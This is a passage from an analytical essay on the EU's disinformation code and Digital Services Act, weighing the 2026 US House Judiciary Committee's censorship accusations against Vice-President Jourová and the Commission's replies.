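The Commission's main argument for the code was speed. It presented the strengthened version as an "early opportunity" to design measures before the DSA applied, and said smaller platforms could also benefit from joining. A code can also cover services outside the law's scope. WhatsApp and Messenger, for example, accepted commitments on misinformation, although Democracy Reporting International says the DSA in principle does not apply to them.

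Free speech is another argument for a code. Mündges and Park, drawing on earlier work by Stasi and Parcu, observe that governments could use binding rules on disinformation to justify censorship, and that such rules struggle to keep up with technology. Self-regulation gives the state less influence, but it leaves private companies with more power and little accountability. Since much disinformation is legal, starting with a code was a reasonable choice. The argument that a code is faster is weaker for AI labels, because Jourová could request them quickly but had no way to compel anyone to comply.

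The code could be both too weak and less than fully voluntary, because companies were pressured mainly to take part, while its weakness was in what it required of them after they joined. Google's staff, for example, felt unable to skip a subgroup in June 2023, but nineteen months later the company dropped every fact-checking commitment for Search and YouTube.

The stronger versions of the two criticisms are harder to reconcile. If the code had been "effectively mandatory", as the House report claims, four of the companies under the most pressure could hardly have dropped 269 measures between them. But critics who say companies could ignore the code without consequence overlook the audits and the burden of justifying an alternative. Those burdens have grown since July 2025, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories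 publish first 2026 reports* describes the first full reporting round under the new status, which covered July to December 2025, after the companies had already dropped those measures.

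## Did EU disinformation policy amount to censorship?

On 3 February 2026 the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives accused the European Commission of a decade-long campaign to censor the internet, including what Americans post. The committee had subpoenaed ten technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, X and OpenAI, for their communications with European officials. Its staff report quotes Google's emails about the disinformation code, names Jourová many times and prints her photograph. The committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) counts more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020.

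The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) called the Digital Services Act a censorship tool. In March 2026, the committee wrote to TikTok about preserving records and accused the European Commission of trying to hide its efforts from the public (House Judiciary Committee, 2026).

The committee's staff chose the documents and wrote the captions, and they call almost any request about content moderation "censorship". But they also published the exhibits, so readers can compare what officials wrote with the committee's interpretation.

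Most of the disputed conduct falls between an order to delete lawful speech, which is plainly censorship, and a request that a company can comfortably refuse, which is not. The House Judiciary Committee cites *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing views the government dislikes. That ruling doesn't bind the Commission, but it suggests asking what the official requested and what could happen to a company that refused.

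### The vaccine email of October 2020

On Friday 30 October 2020, a member of Jourová's cabinet (her personal staff) emailed contacts at Microsoft, Facebook, Twitter, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In the email, included in the House Judiciary Committee's *Disinformation Code Exhibits* (2026), the staffer asked for information by the following Wednesday on which false claims about COVID-19 vaccines were circulating, how users were reacting and how the situation might develop. The stated purpose was to plan "proactive communication efforts" and to help national governments. The staffer also asked whether the platforms would offer space to official health channels.

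Near the end of the email, the staffer made the disputed request for "any relevant updates on your terms of services or content moderation practices", adding "promotion / demotion" in brackets. The staffer said the email had Jourová's "agreement" and that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had "knowledge" of it.

The House Judiciary Committee's summary says that the Commission asked platforms how they planned to "update" their rules, with the approval of both women. The email used "updates" as a noun, most naturally read as a request for any news about the rules. By turning it into a verb, the committee changed a question about whether anything had changed into one that assumes something would. The summary also says the women approved of the request, whereas the email said they knew about it. The committee quotes the original wording correctly later in its report.

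The email still carried some weight because the Commission was about to propose the DSA, and a company could reasonably guess that a vice-president's office hoped to hear of stricter rules. But the staffer did not ask for stricter rules or threaten anyone.

TikTok replied on 4 November that it had told moderators to send anti-vaccination videos to fact-checkers and that it removed verifiably false and harmful claims. The committee stresses that TikTok was "monitoring" satire about vaccines, supposedly to decide whether more censorship was needed. The committee leaves out that TikTok expected to class this satire, such as people pretending to have vaccine reactions, as "non-harmful".

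Later documents support the accusation better. In February 2021, according to a meeting record that the committee quotes, Jourová asked Facebook, Google, TikTok and Twitter what they could do "to have less toxic content" about vaccines. This time she was asking for a result, and "toxic" is not a legal category, so it could easily include harsh but lawful opinions.

On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, Jourová and Breton told TikTok in a joint letter to adapt its policies "in anticipation of the risk-based approach" in the coming DSA. The letter is the most damaging of the documents about Jourová herself. Although the case for acting against war propaganda was unusually strong, two commissioners were asking a company to change its rules and mentioning a law that would soon let the Commission fine it.

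The committee also describes a case from late 2022, which it does not link to Jourová. Fact-checkers had asked platforms to remove an American documentary about vaccines but got no response. Commission staff then asked the platforms to look into it and reply in writing. YouTube answered that it had removed the film for breaking YouTube's own policies. That may well be true, but YouTube acted only after the Commission, its future regulator, had asked about that specific film.

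### The California meeting of May 2024

The second episode concerns Jourová's trip to California to meet technology companies. The House Judiciary Committee's *Internal Platform Exhibits* (2026) contain the emails that arranged her meeting with TikTok. On 27 April 2024 her staff said the trip was to discuss how prepared companies were "ahead of EU elections". On 16 May a TikTok employee asked whether she also wanted to discuss the US election, or mainly Europe. Her staffer replied the next day that they were "interested in both", and asked whether TikTok handled the two very differently. TikTok said its overall approach was much the same.

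TikTok raised the US election as a topic, and Jourová's office agreed to discuss it. The House Judiciary Committee explains this sequence in one passage, but writes in a caption that Jourová "asked to discuss" US election preparations. The committee then infers that the Commission wanted more censorship of content favourable to Donald Trump.

The committee's evidence for that motive is a letter Breton sent to Elon Musk eleven weeks after the meeting. Musk was about to interview Trump live on X, and Breton warned that the Commission would "make full use" of its "toolbox" if the effects spilled over into the EU. Breton, the commissioner who had led work on the DSA, was making a threat about lawful political speech. The committee notes that the Commission tried to present him as acting alone. The letter is good evidence against Breton but very weak evidence of what Jourová wanted in May.

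TikTok's notes of the 28 May meeting describe an hour of conversation about the European elections, Russia, children's safety, the news media and cybersecurity. They don't mention US election preparations. The notes are only a summary, but TikTok's staff had asked about this topic beforehand, so they would probably have written down anything significant.

The committee also claims that Jourová admitted to leading DSA investigations based on "the narrative" rather than the facts. In the notes, she says that she was not into the details of the investigations into children's safety on TikTok and was following "the narrative". That sounds more like she was explaining that another department was handling the case.

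Another remark in the notes is harder to defend. Nine days before voting began in the European elections, Jourová told TikTok that "fringe parties", including some in her own country, were posting "incredible videos" that greatly concerned her. The committee calls this a clear sign that she wanted to use the DSA to silence them. She was talking about political advertising, which TikTok bans. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, replied that advertisements were different from users' own opinions. The notes record no request to remove anything. Even so, a vice-president of the Commission should not complain to a company it regulates about small parties' videos just before an election, unless she can point to a rule they have broken.

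### One rulebook for the whole world

The committee's claim that European policy harms Americans depends more on how platforms write their rules than on such meetings. Most large platforms have one set of rules for all users. YouTube, for example, says that when it removes a video for breaking its guidelines, it does so worldwide. So if the Commission persuades a platform to tighten its rules, the change also applies to American users.

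The committee argues that platforms have no practical alternative. To apply different rules in each country, they would have to know where every user is, which threatens privacy. Users could get around the rules with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Separate rules and moderation teams would also be expensive, especially for small companies.

The committee's best evidence is a TikTok document from March 2024 about new global guidelines, which restricted "coded statements" that "normalize inequitable treatment" and "media presented out of context", among other things. According to the document, TikTok's lawyers had advised that the changes were "mainly related to compliance" with the DSA. For Meta, the committee can show only that the company adjusted its election procedures after talks with the Commission, and the committee says these changes "may"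 have had effects outside Europe.

The House Judiciary Committee's Democrats had already answered the argument when the first report appeared. Their *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* points out that the DSA does not require global rules, and that a decision about a post in Finland need not affect users in the United States or Japan. Companies routinely adapt to national laws elsewhere. In Thomas's Euronews fact-check, *Is the EU really censoring Americans, interfering in elections*, Claes de Vreese, a professor of artificial intelligence and society at the University of Amsterdam, agrees that a single rulebook is the companies' "choice".

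The committee's own exhibits give this reply some support. In November 2023 TikTok told the Commission that a regional team made sure its "global moderation policies are localised as appropriate". TikTok also wrote separate moderation guidance for the Slovak and Polish elections. The privacy objection is also weaker than it looks, because a platform can usually estimate a user's country without tracking their exact location.

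But European officials know that many companies will apply the strictest rules everywhere if separate rules cost more. The committee quotes a *New York Times* report that supporters of the DSA hoped it would change company policies in the United States. The Democrats are right about what the law requires, but the TikTok document suggests that the law had at least some of the effects the committee describes. Those effects do not amount to the EU censoring Americans, since TikTok could have kept its old rules outside Europe.

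### The civil liberties objection

People who reject the committee's argument about America can still object to the policy's effect on Europeans. Disinformation is a vague category, and the DSA requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks that can come from lawful posts. These private companies decide what to demote or remove, usually without a court having reviewed the post.

In a paper on the planned DSA, published among the House Judiciary Committee's exhibits, TikTok argued that a platform facing harsh penalties for removing too little will "inevitably block more and more legitimate speech". Moderators looking for illegal content can use written definitions and case law, but what counts as harmful is much more open to debate and depends on context. TikTok had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the incentive it describes is real, because wrongly deleting a post mostly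 harms the person who wrote it, while wrongly leaving one up could contribute to a fine for the platform.

Four days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, the Commission sent TikTok a spreadsheet of at least 63 "problematic" accounts, according to the House Judiciary Committee. The DSA's main duties had applied to TikTok for about a month. The committee itself considered some of the accounts objectionable. But the spreadsheet described one account on Slovak politics as having content that "most probably complies" with TikTok's rules, and described another as dealing with politics "often in a misleading way".

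TikTok banned 19 of the accounts, five of them for spreading hate. It found no violations, or very minor ones, on 16 others, including satirical accounts about politics. So it did not simply obey, and some of the bans may have been justified under its existing rules. The list is still troubling because, days before an election, a regulator that could fine TikTok gave it the names of people engaged in lawful political debate. This is better evidence for the censorship charge than either episode involving Jourová's office, but nothing in the committee's account connects her to it.

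Platforms also had ways to protect that election without judging opinions. TikTok told the Commission that it had shut down a covert network of 69 accounts with 2,154 followers, which operated from Slovakia and spread pro-Russian content. It identified the network by its deceptive behaviour. Acting against fake accounts raises far fewer free-speech problems than listing misleading commentators.

Digital-rights groups have made similar criticisms without rejecting the DSA. In October 2023, Access Now and other organisations wrote to Breton after he sent platforms warnings about the Israel–Hamas war. They objected that he treated disinformation like illegal content, although the law handles the two differently, and they wanted him to read the law more carefully.

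The US committee goes much further, calling the DSA itself a "comprehensive digital censorship law" and listing Access Now among the groups that help regulators to censor. The committee requested Access Now's documents in July 2025, and quotes the group as telling a Commission workshop that moderation should "go beyond illegal content". If the quotation is fair, it is hard to reconcile with the letter to Breton. Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee say that free-speech advocates have mostly worried about future enforcement, and about companies removing too much content to avoid fines, rather than about the law itself. The Democrats share some of that concern, and accept that the DSA "has its flaws".

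### How the Commission and others replied

The Commission called the 2026 report "pure nonsense". Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the accusations were "completely unfounded" and pointed to Europe's high rankings for freedom of expression. He said that only the DSA had made it possible to reverse almost 30% of the 24.5 million content moderation decisions Meta took in the EU in the first half of 2025, and called this "the opposite" of censorship.

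Taken literally, that would mean Meta reversed about seven million decisions in six months. The number would be much smaller if Regnier meant the share of appealed decisions that were reversed, and his statement does not make clear whether he did.

Even if he is right that Meta reversed 30% of its decisions, that answers only part of the accusation. The DSA protects speech by requiring platforms to let users complain about decisions and take disputes to an outside body. An appeal can correct a moderator who applied a rule wrongly, but it does not help someone whose post did break a rule that the platform had tightened under pressure. A 30% reversal rate would also mean that Meta had made a great many mistakes.

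Regnier's other example is more convincing. The Commission has opened an investigation into whether Meta secretly reduced the reach of political content in Europe. A regulator that only wanted less political speech would have little reason to do that. The Commission's first DSA fine, against X, also does not fit the committee's account well. It was for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricted access for researchers, not for failing to delete posts. The committee calls those grounds a pretext for punishing X's defence of free speech.

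Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, told Thomas that the law does not single out conservative views or American companies, and that political censorship is "exactly what the DSA is trying to prevent". She is right about the text, which protects fundamental rights from its first article. But it also covers risks from lawful content, and civil liberties critics object to how officials use that part.

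De Vreese disputes that the meetings were secret. He was invited to two of the meetings in the report but attended neither. He says the Dutch regulator had announced its meeting online. In his view, officials wanted to exchange information and show examples of risks. He considers debate about how the Commission applies the DSA "completely fair", but calls it "ridiculous" to dismiss the whole law as censorship.

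The committee's Democrats were answering the 2025 report, so they do not discuss the vaccine email or the California trip, but they show that this earlier report was careless with context. The report said that a Commission workshop labelled the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In the workshop's hypothetical case, someone posted the phrase with a picture of a woman in a hijab captioned "Terrorist in disguise", and repeatedly sent harassing messages to a 16-year-old girl. In another of the report's examples, a Polish body asked TikTok to remove a post about electric cars, and TikTok refused.

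The Democrats' main statistic is less helpful. They cite Commission figures indicating that platforms make more than 99% of moderation decisions on their own initiative to enforce their own rules, and that official orders against illegal content account for less than 0.001% of removals. Direct orders are therefore rare, but the Republicans mainly object that officials influence the rules themselves, and a platform enforcing rules written under pressure would produce the same figures. The Democrats also remarked on the "dearth of actual examples" in the first report, but the Slovak list in the second makes that point less persuasive.

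Jourová left office in 2024, and Thomas does not quote a response from her to the 2026 report. While in office, she said that free speech has limits, which is consistent with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. But this is a weaker defence of informal requests to reduce "toxic" content, because those requests were not based on a law that users could challenge in court.

In December 2025, before the report appeared, the US government imposed visa bans on Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation, but not on Jourová.
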